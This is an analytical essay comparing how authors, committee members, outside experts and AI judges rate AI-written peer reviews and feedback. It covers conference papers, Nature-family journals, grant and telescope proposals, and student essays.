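Length bias may account for some of the praise. At NeurIPS, padding reviews raised their scores for coverage by more than the AI's lead in thoroughness at AAAI-26, and the AAAI-26 organisers did not adjust their comparison for length. But padding had a much smaller effect on the other specific scores, so it is less likely to explain the AI's lead in finding technical errors.

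AAAI has continued the pilot for its 2027 conference and said that it would revise the system in response to feedback and analysis from AAAI-26. The University of Texas at Austin has also set up a survey of AI reviews at another conference, EMNLP 2026 (*Study Details*, 2026).

### Reviews with and without a verdict

Authors may have preferred the AI reviews partly because those reviews never recommended rejection. AAAI-26 accepted 17.6% of submissions, so many authors were comparing a human review that had contributed to their paper's rejection with an AI review that gave no score. Outcome bias like that of the NeurIPS authors would lower their ratings of the human reviews but have little effect on their ratings of the AI reviews.

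The bias may have been stronger than at NeurIPS because authors rejected in Phase 1 of AAAI-26 received their reviews together with the rejection. At NeurIPS, authors did not yet know the decision.

A rough calculation suggests how large the effect could be. Suppose that a favourable verdict raised authors' scores for thoroughness by 0.97 points compared with an unfavourable one, as it did for coverage at NeurIPS, that 70% of the human reviews leaned towards rejection, and that authors would rate a review with no verdict halfway between the two. The human reviews would then score about 0.19 points lower, on average, than equally good reviews without a verdict. That would explain a substantial part, but not all, of a lead of about half a point.

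The smaller differences among committee members fit this explanation, since they had no paper at stake. But authors also had better reasons to like the AI reviews. They know their work well enough to recognise a real error quickly, and they can use detailed suggestions when they resubmit elsewhere.

Comparing authors of accepted and rejected papers would help distinguish these explanations. If outcome bias is responsible, the AI's lead should be largest among rejected authors and shrink or even reverse among accepted ones. The organisers' significance tests separate authors from committee members but not accepted papers from rejected ones. The role of outcome bias at AAAI-26 is therefore an inference from the NeurIPS results.

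*To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026), a smaller study, comes close to covering the missing group. It surveyed 56 authors at two small computer science venues, LifeCLEF 2025 and CVWW 2026, where each paper received human reviews and an AI review labelled as such. Of these authors, 82% said they had used some of the AI's comments in the final version of their paper, so at least four-fifths had a paper accepted.

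Here the AI was often harsher than the human reviewers. At LifeCLEF, the researchers found the model's first attempts too positive and told it to act more like "a Reviewer 2", academic slang for a hostile referee. At CVWW, one author got two accepts and a weak accept from the human reviewers, while the AI's verdict averaged a weak reject. The author complained that the AI had greatly exaggerated limitations he or she had acknowledged in the paper.

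Of the 56 authors, 84% found the AI review useful, and 80% said it raised issues that the human reviewers missed. But more than half trusted it less than the human reviews, and over 40% found it less useful. Leblanc and Picek therefore found no general preference for AI reviews, as outcome bias predicts for a group of mostly successful authors whose AI reviewer was strict.

Other differences between the two studies could also explain it. The AAAI-26 system wrote and checked each review in several steps, while the chatbot at the smaller venues worked from one set of instructions, with a single follow-up at LifeCLEF. LifeCLEF papers describe competition entries, but the chatbot wrongly criticised some of them for lacking the novelty and extra experiments expected of a full research article. It asked one author why they had not run a test with available data, although the paper said the data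 were not available. About two-thirds of the authors reported at least minor inaccuracies, so they may have had good reason to trust the AI less.

### Errors planted in 120 papers

Alongside the survey, the organisers tested their system on planted errors. They took 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference and had a language model make 783 altered copies, each with one error. The errors matched the system's five stages. For example, the model might remove an important comparison from the experiments or misinterpret the data. The system reviewed each copy, and another model judged whether the review had named the error and quoted the altered passage.

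The full system identified 64% of the errors. A single prompt, with no separate stages, identified 43%.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system did best on correctness, which survey respondents had praised, and worst on significance, the subject of their most common complaint. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the errors in that category, but the final review left some of them out, which partly explains the weak result.

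Two people inspected a random sample of 35 planted errors and agreed that 22 were real scientific errors that a review should mention. They agreed that nine were too minor to mention and disagreed about the other four. A reviewer who sensibly ignored a trivial error would lose a point on this test, so the benchmark partly rewards the nitpicking that respondents disliked. The model's judging looks more reliable, since people agreed with it in 39 of the 40 cases they checked.

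The test shows that the staged system has better recall than a single prompt. It doesn't show whether the system catches more errors than people would, because the organisers did not give the altered papers to human reviewers. They also did not check whether the reviews' other comments were correct, so the test does not measure precision.

The benchmark can't confirm the survey ratings either. It used papers from a different year, and no survey respondent rated the reviews it produced. The organisers could have tested whether people are more satisfied with reviews that catch errors by asking them to rate some of these reviews, then comparing the ratings of reviews that caught the error with those of reviews that missed it.

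### Which comments authors accept

The AAAI-26 survey covered whole reviews, so it can't show which comments pleased people. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) collected reactions to single comments. In 38 sessions, researchers uploaded their own manuscripts to a review system built on Anthropic's Claude models, gave comments a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and rated the whole review on five-point scales.

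Authors accepted 81% of the 378 comments in the analysis. Accepting a comment meant agreeing with it; the study did not check whether anyone changed a manuscript.

| Part of the review | Comments | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recommendation | 31 | 94% |
| Strengths | 90 | 92% |
| Questions | 68 | 79% |
| To-do list | 107 | 78% |
| Weaknesses | 82 | 68% |

Teo and colleagues compare the to-do list with the weaknesses and conclude that the system is good at suggesting next steps, but that authors sometimes find its criticisms misplaced. With so few comments, though, the ten-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The 24-point gap between strengths and weaknesses is much harder to explain that way.

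Authors may simply enjoy praise, but strengths are also easier to get right. Papers usually state their contributions, and a model can repeat them without checking anything. To identify a weakness, it has to find something the authors missed or left out. Some of the rejected criticisms were probably wrong.

The overall recommendations may have been widely accepted partly because they were lenient. The system was told to act as "a caring mentor", though also to criticize poor research. In another test, a version of the system gave 50 rejected conference papers an average score of 6.44 out of 10, where 6 means a weak accept. The authors had probably improved many of those papers after they were rejected, so the scores are not necessarily too high.

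Authors who said the review was beneficial also tended to say it would improve their manuscript (a correlation of 0.76), and those who found it helpful tended to say they would use the system again (0.74). These correlations are less informative than they look, because each compares two answers the same person gave about the same review. Someone pleased with the review would probably rate it highly on all four questions, whether or not the manuscript improved.

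Authors who considered a review more critical tended to find it less helpful (correlation −0.29) and to be less keen to use the system again (−0.31). If approval falls as criticism rises, a developer who aims for approval has a reason to tone the criticism down. However, these correlations are weak, and with 38 sessions the 95% interval for each runs from about −0.6 to just above zero, so there may be no relationship. Harsher reviews may also have been less accurate, in which case authors were right to find them less helpful.

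Teo and colleagues also tested how well the system finds errors by running a version of it on 211 papers that researchers had withdrawn because of an error. The system raised a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal notice for 26% of the papers, and exactly the same problem for 16%. The papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning, so it may do better on manuscripts like those in the user study. But authors' approval is little evidence of recall, because authors can rate only the comments a review contains, and a review that misses a fatal error can still get a thumbs-up for every comment.

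They conclude that the system needs refinement to reduce overly critical comments. The study includes no outside check of the 26 weaknesses that authors did not accept. Removing similar criticisms would improve the system's precision if those 26 were false. But if some were true, authors would be happier with the new version and would learn less about what was wrong with their papers.

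## Nature-family papers: outside experts check each criticism

When an author rejects an AI system's criticism, someone with no stake in the paper has to check whether the criticism is right. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge the human and AI reviews of 82 papers, one criticism at a time. Most of the papers had appeared in *Nature Communications* and the rest in *Nature* and its other sister journals. They ranged from particle physics to neurology, and each scientist judged reviews of papers in a field they knew.

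The journals had published the original reviews, and the authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts online, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human ones. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could open the paper's figures, supplementary files and computer code, run programs, and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. They were told to make at most five criticisms, put the most serious first and leave out minor matters. They averaged 4.2 criticisms per review, while the human reviewers, who had no such limit, averaged 8.8.

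### Three questions about each criticism

The researchers split the human reviews into single criticisms, following the reviewers' own bullet points, numbering and paragraphs. For each criticism, an expert answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If any part of it was wrong or unclear, the answer was no and the judging stopped.
2. Is it significant? A significant criticism would help to improve the paper. A marginally significant one, such as a note about a typo, was worth keeping. If the review would be better without it, the judging stopped.
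3. Does the reviewer support it with enough evidence or reasoning?

One of the papers described a wireless health-monitoring patch with a motion sensor that took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini opened the code supplied with the paper and found an instruction to wait half a second on each cycle, which would limit the patch to about two readings a second. At that rate, the patch could not have produced the paper's frequency measurements. Gemini quoted both the claim and the lines of code. Both experts who judged this criticism marked it correct, significant and sufficiently supported. One remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find the problem.

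Other criticisms failed earlier questions. Claude criticized a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper contained an equation for doing so, so the criticism failed the first question. Claude also correctly pointed out that another paper's table used the wrong name for a measure of accuracy, but the experts considered this only marginally significant.

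The study's composite score measures precision strictly, as the share of a reviewer's criticisms that an expert marked correct, fully significant and sufficiently supported.

### GPT-5.2 against the best human reviewer

After judging each criticism, the expert picked the best and worst of the paper's human reviewers. The table gives averages across papers. Significance scores run from 0 to 2 and cover only correct criticisms.

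| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 3 to 20 points). The other two models' smaller leads could easily be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

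The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer. Experts rejected about 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as incorrect or unclear, compared with 8% of the human's. GPT-5.2 still did better overall because experts rated 68% of its correct criticisms fully significant, compared with 53% of the human's.

The same experts were less favorable to GPT-5.2 when they compared whole reviews, judging its review at least as good as the best human one for only 48.6% of papers. One likely reason is that the best human reviews contained more criticisms. They had about ten each, five of which passed all three questions, while GPT-5.2's had about four, two or three of which passed.

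### Length and thoroughness

Rating each criticism separately removes most of the length bias that padding produced at NeurIPS. A repeated summary or a pasted abstract contains no criticism to rate, and a trivial criticism lowers the reviewer's average.

Length can still affect the rating of a single criticism. The AI reviewers had to support each criticism with quotations and follow every quotation with five to seven sentences of comment, while many human criticisms were only a few sentences long. The extra text may have made the AI criticisms look better supported than they were. It also gave the models more chances to make a mistake, and a criticism with even one mistake failed the first question.

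An average per criticism also favours short reviews. A reviewer who made one excellent point and missed everything else would score 100%. Kim and colleagues describe the five-item limit as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, and they gave every paper equal weight so that long reviews would not dominate. But even with equal weighting, the models had to pick their most serious points, while the human reviewers also listed small ones. The limit may explain why the AI criticisms scored so well on significance here, even though respondents to the AAAI-26 survey complained that AI reviews dwelt on minor issues.

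The design can therefore show that the criticisms in a short list from GPT-5.2 are more reliably useful than those in a full review by a good human reviewer, but not which of them is more thorough, because nobody knows what the models would have written without the limit. Asking human reviewers for their five most serious criticisms would have made the comparison fairer.

### What the AI reviewers added and repeated

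To measure overlap, the researchers formed 65,704 pairs of criticisms, each about the same paper, and used GPT-5.4 to classify whether both made the same complaint about the same part of that paper. GPT-5.4's labels matched people's on 93% of 164 test pairs, but none of those pairs compared criticisms from two human reviewers.

Of the AI criticisms, 26% had not been raised by any human reviewer. Experts marked 82% of these correct, about the same as for the other AI criticisms (84%), so most were real observations that the human reviewers had missed. They were somewhat less likely than the others to be highly significant. The study of computer architecture submissions would have counted all of them as false alarms, because no human comment matched them.

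The AI reviewers often repeated one another. Among pairs of criticisms from different models, 21% matched, compared with 3% of pairs from different people. These figures exaggerate the contrast because the match rate falls as reviews get longer, even when reviewers agree completely. If two reviewers make the same five criticisms, 5 of the 25 possible pairs match, or 20%, but if they make the same ten, only 10 of 100 do.

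In the 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, another AI reviewer also raised about 76% of the AI criticisms, while another human also raised about 55% of the human ones. This may understate the difference, because the human reviews were longer, which gave each human criticism more chances of a match.

Because of this repetition, a second AI review adds less for an author than a second human one. Panels of three human reviewers averaged 3.9 useful criticisms per paper, counting only those that passed all three questions and that nobody else on the panel had raised. Replacing one of the three with an AI left that number unchanged and gave the author fewer criticisms to read. Panels of three AI reviewers averaged 1.8, partly because of the five-item limit.

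### Recurring weaknesses

The experts could also comment freely, and the researchers sorted 260 of their complaints about the AI reviews into 16 kinds. Five kinds account for nearly three-quarters of the total:

- Ignorance of what is normal in the field (54 complaints). GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for withholding details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis, but the expert said that CERN keeps such details internal.
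- Harsh, irrelevant or unrealistic demands (46), such as criticising a study for lacking data that its authors had no way to collect.
- Claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37). Gemini overlooked a description of MRI methods that had no heading of its own.
- Repetition among the three AI reviewers (28).
- Vague or wordy criticism with no clear recommendation (24).

The experts also praised the AI reviewers, most often for checking statistics (45 comments) and reading code (28). Kim and colleagues conclude that human reviewers do not share the 16 weaknesses, but the count covers only comments about AI reviews, so it doesn't measure how often human reviewers make the same mistakes.

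### The outside expert as a standard

Outside experts know the subject and, unlike authors, have no reason to mark down a criticism because it hurts. However, they often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Two experts judged 908 of the criticisms. At least one expert called 165 of them incorrect, but both did so for only 36. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but this figure is high largely because the experts judged most criticisms correct. On average, an expert rejected about 11% of the 908, and two people who each rejected 11% at random would still agree 80% of the time.

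Random disagreement of this kind tends to shrink the measured differences between reviewers, so it probably doesn't explain GPT-5.2's lead. But it does make one expert's verdict on one criticism weak evidence. After correcting for chance agreement, the experts agreed more about AI criticisms than about human ones, perhaps because an AI error such as overlooking a whole section is easy to confirm.

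The experts also knew which criticisms came from AI, because their forms labelled the reviewers. They may have scored the AI reviewers too low if they were prejudiced against AI, as the trainee teachers seemed to be, or too high if they expected little from AI and were too easily impressed.

Outside experts lack some of what authors know. One expert wrote that the core data on the wireless patch were basically wrong "if this code is correct". Only the authors could say whether they had released the same code they used in their experiments. The researchers left the authors' published replies out of the study, and no author saw the AI criticisms. Comparing those replies with the experts' verdicts on the human criticisms would have shown how often authors had a good answer that the experts missed.

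The experts also spent little time on each criticism, about seven minutes including reading the paper. Some admitted that they had not checked the code or did not know a particular method. One accepted several criticisms as reasonable despite not being an expert in the analysis.

Experts may also share their field's bad habits. One dismissed an AI reviewer's concern about statistics by saying that machine-learning researchers no longer care much about statistical rigour. Another replied that a practice the AI had criticised was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. The study counts both comments as evidence that the AI reviewers did not understand the field's norms. Someone affected by the research, such as a doctor who relies on the paper, might side with the AI.

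All 82 papers were eventually published, so probably few had fatal flaws. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether AI reviewers can recognise a paper that a journal should reject. During training, the models may also have learned about some of these papers or their published reviews, which blocking websites could not prevent. In nine comments, experts complained that an AI reviewer had relied on evidence that appeared after the manuscript.

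### The benchmark and the 95.5% score

Because expert judging is too slow to repeat for every new model, Kim and colleagues built an automatic test, PeerReview Bench, from 78 of the papers. It measures recall, the share of the human reviewers' fully approved criticisms that an AI reviewer also raises. With a limit of five criticisms, none of the 12 models tested exceeded 39% recall. The limit itself lowers recall, since half the papers have eight or more approved criticisms.

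Precision is the composite score from the main study, except that another AI model judges these new criticisms because no expert has seen them.

The researchers then used the benchmark to test their own review service, CMU Paper Reviewer. Running on GPT-5.4 with a limit of 15 criticisms, it reached a precision of 95.5%. A rival from Stanford scored 59.8%, and another, OpenAIReview, scored 57.6%. The University of Chicago's *UChicago researchers build a tool to help fix peer review* is about OpenAIReview.

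The AI judge gave all three of these scores, and the 45 scientists rated none of the three services. Readers of CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a web page promoting the service, could easily think the 95.5% came from the scientists, because it appears in a description of how they evaluated AI reviews. The page also lists an average of 4.7 criticisms per paper for the service. According to the research paper, the version that scored 95.5% averaged 7.35 criticisms, while one that averaged 4.73 scored 71.5%.

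The AI judge is more generous than the experts. The three models from the main study also took the benchmark, writing new reviews under the same five-item limit:

| Model | Composite score from experts | Precision from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but GPT-5.2 gained 29 points and Gemini only 3. The reviews were new and four papers were missing, but neither change seems large enough to explain GPT-5.2's gain. The instructions probably explain part of it. Experts had to reject a criticism if any part of it was wrong, while the AI judge had to accept one if its main point was correct, even if a supporting claim was false. The AI judge also had a looser definition of significance.

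Technical language can mislead AI judges as well. GPT-5.4 accepted 13 of the 36 criticisms that two experts had both rejected, and AI reviewers had written ten of those 13. The researchers also advise caution when the judge and the reviewer are from the same model family.

The service's 95.5% therefore can't be compared with the 48.2% that experts gave the best human reviewers. Its 36-point lead over its nearest rival is also uncertain, because the AI judge's leniency varied by up to 26 points from one model to another. The service may still be the best of the three. Some of the scientists could test this by judging a sample of criticisms from each service without knowing which service wrote them.

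## Grant and telescope proposals: applicants' ratings and peers' ratings

People who apply for a grant or for time on a telescope usually get comments along with the decision. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), an observatory in Chile, first asked applicants to rate these comments, found that their ratings depended on the decision, and switched to asking other reviewers. Humans wrote the comments, but a funder that wants to evaluate AI feedback also has to choose whose ratings to use.

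ALMA receives about 1,700 proposals a year, and applicants ask for more than seven times as much observing time as it has. Since 2021 the applicants have done most of the reviewing themselves. Each team names a member to review ten proposals by other teams, and ALMA rejects the team's own proposal if that person doesn't. The reviewers don't meet. Each one ranks the ten assigned proposals from 1 (best) to 10 and comments on each. Every applicant then gets ten comments, word for word, with the rank each reviewer gave.

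### Two surveys at ALMA

In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) report applicants' ratings of review comments from Cycles 8 to 10 of ALMA's yearly calls for proposals, and reviewers' ratings from Cycle 12.

| | Applicants, 2021–2023 | Other reviewers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments rated | On their own proposal | On proposals they had also reviewed |
| Rank visible | Yes | No |
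| Best category | 22% very helpful | 54% high quality |
| Middle category | 49% somewhat helpful | 36% adequate |
| Worst categories | 27% inaccurate or unhelpful, 2% unprofessional | 10% low quality |

*Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) first reported that applicants tended to rate a comment higher when it came with a good rank. This looks like the outcome bias that Goldberg and colleagues measured at NeurIPS, and ALMA gives it as the reason for changing the survey. As at NeurIPS, though, some of the low ratings may have been deserved, since the Cycle 8 analysis also found that reviewers who said they knew little about a proposal's field tended to give the proposal a poorer rank.

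In Cycle 12, ALMA showed reviewers a random selection of comments by others, without the ranks or the writers' names. The 228 reviewers who took part gave 3,420 ratings, or 15 each on average.

The two surveys used different rating categories, so the fall in bad ratings, from 29% to 10%, doesn't measure the size of the applicants' bias. A comment that makes one useful point without any detail fits ALMA's definition of "adequate", while an applicant might have called it somewhat helpful or unhelpful. The surveys also covered different years, and only 21% of eligible reviewers answered the later one. Those who did were more engaged than the rest and wrote longer comments themselves. ALMA could measure the effect of seeing the rank by showing it to a random half of the raters.

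The raters in the new survey know the proposal because they have reviewed it, and they have nothing to gain from a kind comment about it. But they can't tell whether a comment misread what the applicant meant, or whether it helped with the next application.

Even with the ranks hidden, raters may also be biased against comments that conflict with their own view of a proposal. A comment's tone often reveals the reviewer's opinion, and ALMA's reviewers often disagree. Two of them put the same pair of proposals in the same order only 56% to 57% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Someone who ranked a proposal first may therefore think poorly of a harsh comment on it, even if the comment is right.

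Ratings hardly varied with the expertise of the person who wrote the comment. Perhaps people outside a field write equally good comments, or perhaps raters rewarded the writing more than the judgement behind it. ALMA defined a high-quality review as clear, specific and constructive, and a reviewer or a language model can write that way about a subject without knowing it well. If raters did mainly reward the writing, they would overrate AI comments in the same survey. Carpenter and Corvillón describe the ratings as subjective, and they do not report whether longer comments scored higher.

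Even if only 10% of comments are poor, most applicants will get one. If poor comments are spread at random, the chance that at least one of an applicant's ten comments is poor is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

so about 65% of applicants can truthfully complain of a bad review. Under the panel system that ALMA used before, each applicant got a single report, and the same 10% would have affected one applicant in ten. An applicant asked about the whole package may be thinking mainly of its worst comment.

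ALMA now follows up with reviewers whose comments fall short, and its Cycle 13 guidelines describe high-, adequate- and low-quality reviews in more detail.

### Faults planted in six British proposals

Neither ALMA survey had an independent measure of quality. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) created one for AI reviewers by damaging real proposals. They took six computer science applications to the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and designed 42 alterations. Some made the budget implausible, for example by cutting a researcher's time from 40% to 1%. Others removed evidence of a team member's skills, replaced exact numbers with "many", or deleted explanations of acronyms.

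The proposals were confidential, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model small enough to run on an isolated computer. They tested three systems. One reviewed the whole proposal with a single prompt, and another reviewed it section by section. In the third, called a "council", the model played five characters, such as a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic, who reviewed the proposal and ranked one another's reviews. A chair then combined the reviews.

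Overall, the systems detected 21.2% of the planted faults, according to a panel of three other AI models.

| System | Faults detected | Share of its claims that were critical |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 17% | 42% |
| Section by section | 29% | 48% |
| Council | 17% | 22% |

The model was best at detecting mismatches between the proposal and the aims of the funding call, finding 41% of them. The researchers had created these mismatches by changing the call, and they suspect that the model detected them because its training data included many such calls. The model detected only 6% of the faults in clarity and never detected a missing acronym explanation, probably because it could infer the meaning.

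The 21.2% figure is a poor guide to what stronger models can do. It also can't be compared with human performance, because no human reviewer read the damaged proposals. Many reviewers might have ignored a missing linking phrase too.

The researchers also wanted to know whether AI comments add anything to human ones. Two of the proposals had four expert reviews each. The researchers split these reviews and the AI reviews of the same proposals into individual claims. They then asked experienced EPSRC reviewers to judge human and AI claims, including AI claims that no human reviewer had made, by saying whether each was valid, how far they agreed with it, and how much it should affect the score.

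The AI's claims were judged largely valid, but many of them were about compliance. On ethics, for example, the AI systems asked about data protection rules and environmental sustainability, while the human reviewers mostly just said that the arrangements were adequate. Experienced reviewers considered such points too minor for a funding panel. An applicant might still be glad to hear about them before submitting, so the same comment could deserve a good rating from her and a poor one from a panel member.

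The judges agreed more with praise than with criticism, and this tendency was stronger for claims written by AI. The correlation between how favourable a claim was and how much the judges agreed with it was 0.26 for human claims, 0.43 for the single prompt, 0.61 for the section-by-section system and 0.73 for the council. Teo and colleagues found a similar preference among authors, but these judges had not written the proposals, so vanity can't explain their preference. The AI's criticisms may have been weaker than its praise.

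Yet the judges also tended to agree more with the council's claims than with those of the section-by-section system, which had detected far more of the planted faults. A funder choosing between the two by these ratings would probably pick the one that misses more faults. The council wrote mostly praise, which is easier to agree with. The section-by-section system may also have raised more false alarms, in which case its lower ratings were partly deserved. The comparison used 198 AI claims about two proposals. The judges saw one section at a time, so they couldn't check a claim against the rest of the proposal, and they worked at the same university as the applicants.

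### Reviewers who helped to build the tool

Ratings can also depend on whether the rater helped make the system. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe two AI tools they built for public funding programmes in Portugal. The larger programme reimburses people for home improvements that save energy, such as new windows or solar panels. It received about 80,000 applications with eleven documents each. Its tool reads the documents, compares them with the application form, and shows the reviewer which items match and which need a manual check.

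Reviewers who had worked on the tool's development strongly appreciated it. Those who started using it later had mixed opinions. Many of the most experienced found it very useful and estimated that it saved them up to 40% of their time. Others struggled to understand it or lost confidence after it made mistakes, though most of these were minor or false alarms.

People who help to build something may be reluctant to criticise it. But they learn what it can't do, so a false alarm surprises them less, and they can have it adapted to the way they work. Keen reviewers are probably also more likely to volunteer. Marques and colleagues give no scores or sizes for the two groups, so their account doesn't show which of these explanations are right. An organisation that surveys only its pilot team can still expect a more favourable answer than it will get from everyone else.

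Other evidence suggests that the tool helped. Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1%, and in a test on 200 applications, 88% of the tool's outputs were accurate. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. But people appeal mainly when they are refused, so appeals would also fall if later applications were stronger and more of them succeeded.

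The second programme, which helps small companies expand abroad, shows how easily reviewers' use of AI text can be mistaken for evidence of its quality. The AI summarises applications of more than 50 pages. On 50 old applications, which reviewers had summarised without AI, the similarity between its summaries and theirs was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. On 11 new ones, for which reviewers had the tool, it was 0.99. Marques and colleagues call this a substantial gain in quality. A simpler explanation is that reviewers were copying the AI's text. Copying would save them time, but the higher similarity would not show whether the summaries were right.

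### Screening for the funder at "la Caixa"

In Portugal, the AI's output went to someone who was going to read the application anyway, but the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses AI to help decide which proposals its reviewers never see. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. The foundation's health research programme gets 500 to 700 applications a year and funds fewer than 7% of them. Three language models, trained on past proposals and their reviewers' scores, each sort the new proposals into a top, middle or bottom class. If all three put a proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on earlier selection committees look at it, and either can send it on to full review.

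The models classify proposals for the funder and produce charts showing which sections raised or lowered a proposal's score. They write no comments, although Science|Business called this generative AI, so the applicant has no feedback to rate. By contrast, Western University's *Automated Grant Feedback* predicts reviewers' criticisms for applicants before they submit, so the applicant is both the user and the recipient of the feedback.

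The foundation first tested its models in secret alongside a normal selection round, so the results could be checked independently. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and human checkers decided that 30 of those should stay in. The system would have removed the other 86, but one of them, which was unlike the projects that usually succeed, won a grant in the normal process. The checkers also reviewed 13 proposals that the models had not flagged and rejected one that later won funding.

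The checkers worried that knowing about the flag would push them to agree with it, but they overruled 26% of the flags in the trial and 36% the following year, when the foundation put the system into use. That year the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the foundation removed 63. Nobody knows how many of those 63 deserved a grant, because they never reached peer review.

The foundation also plans to add the rejected proposals to the training data as examples of weak ones. If the models and the checkers wrongly reject an unusual idea, the next version will learn that such ideas are bad, and the data will contain no reviewer's score to correct the error.

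Even on the funder's side, many of the checkers questioned whether the savings justified the effort, and suggested a lottery among proposals that pass the initial screening. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) write in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that a full review requires three detailed expert reports, so removing 63 proposals saves about 189 reports. Doing so takes 196 checks, two for each flagged proposal. The foundation answers that a check takes much less work than a full report, because the checker only has to decide whether there is reasonable doubt.

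A wrong dismissal harms applicants, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wrote that researchers must be able to contest one. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*, a later paper by Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, says that the "la Caixa" Foundation is using the algorithm. But the foundation's guidelines for its 2026 health research call allow no redress or appeal when a proposal fails the eligibility stage.

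### Applicants, officers and panel members on the same feedback

No published study appears to have asked applicants, programme officers and panel members to rate the same AI feedback on grant proposals. The closest equivalent is the AAAI-26 survey of authors and committee members, reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), but it covered papers, not grants. UCSF's *Using Large Language Models for Educational Grant Review* covered only one of the three groups, comparing AI feedback with comments that programme leaders had compiled.

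Work on AI scores suggests that reviewers and panel members might well disagree about AI feedback. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had several models score 2,267 British applications. The best model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its average correlation with an individual panel member's ranking was only 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. Panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably brought their rankings closer together, and the model was given only part of each application. Still, the model looks much worse when judged against panel members than against reviewers.

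To fill the gap, a funder could produce an AI report on each application, with no score or recommendation. The applicant, the programme officer and several panel members would rate each comment separately, on the same form. A random half of the applicants would rate the comments before learning the decision and the rest afterwards, which would show how much the decision affects their ratings. The researchers could pad some of the reports to test whether length alone raises ratings.

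The study would also need an independent measure of quality. Outside experts could check whether each comment is correct. When applicants revise and resubmit, new reviewers could compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which. Faults could be planted in proposals shown to officers and panel members, but not in those shown to applicants, who would recognise the damage to their own work. Later results could also serve as a measure, but only for accepted projects, because rejected ones get no chance to produce a paper. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) compared AI and human rankings of proposals for a neutron source with the publications that followed, and found the AI no worse at picking productive projects.

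AI raters would be a poor substitute for human ones. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written proposals almost identical average scores, 3.51 and 3.52 out of 5. AI reviewers scored the AI-written ones about a point higher. If their preference for AI writing extends to feedback, they would overrate AI comments too.

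Confidentiality is probably the main obstacle to such a study. Thelwall and colleagues had to work on an offline system that the British funder controlled, so a funder would most likely have to run the study itself. ALMA would be a good place to run it with telescope proposals. Almost every team there supplies a reviewer, usually the lead applicant, so the same astronomer could rate AI comments on her own proposal and on somebody else's. If she rated only the comments on her own proposal harshly, general strictness would not explain it.

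## Essays: students' ratings, teachers' ratings and revised drafts

Researchers can rarely check feedback on a grant proposal against what the applicant does next. Feedback on students' work is easier to check, because students revise their drafts and take tests afterwards. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, compared students' and experienced teachers' opinions of the same AI comments.

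### Likes and teachers' ratings on 20,255 drafts

The 1,899 students were taking a compulsory online English course in their second year of university. They wrote up to seven essays of 200 to 250 words and could submit three drafts of each. After submitting a draft, a student saw an automatic score and could open a feedback screen. Each comment there highlighted an error, explained it and suggested what to do, but the student had to make the correction. Students could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any comment and write a reason for a thumbs-down.

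The software logged which comments each student viewed and stored every draft. Coyne and colleagues could therefore have checked whether a highlighted error was still there in the next draft. They analysed views and clicks but not edits, so their paper doesn't show which comments students acted on.

Half of the students never opened the feedback screen. The others viewed 19,470 of the 144,790 comments and rated about 3% of those they viewed, for just under 600 ratings in total. Of these, 92% were likes and 45 were dislikes. Ten students clicked a median of 18.5 times each and probably account for about a third of the ratings.

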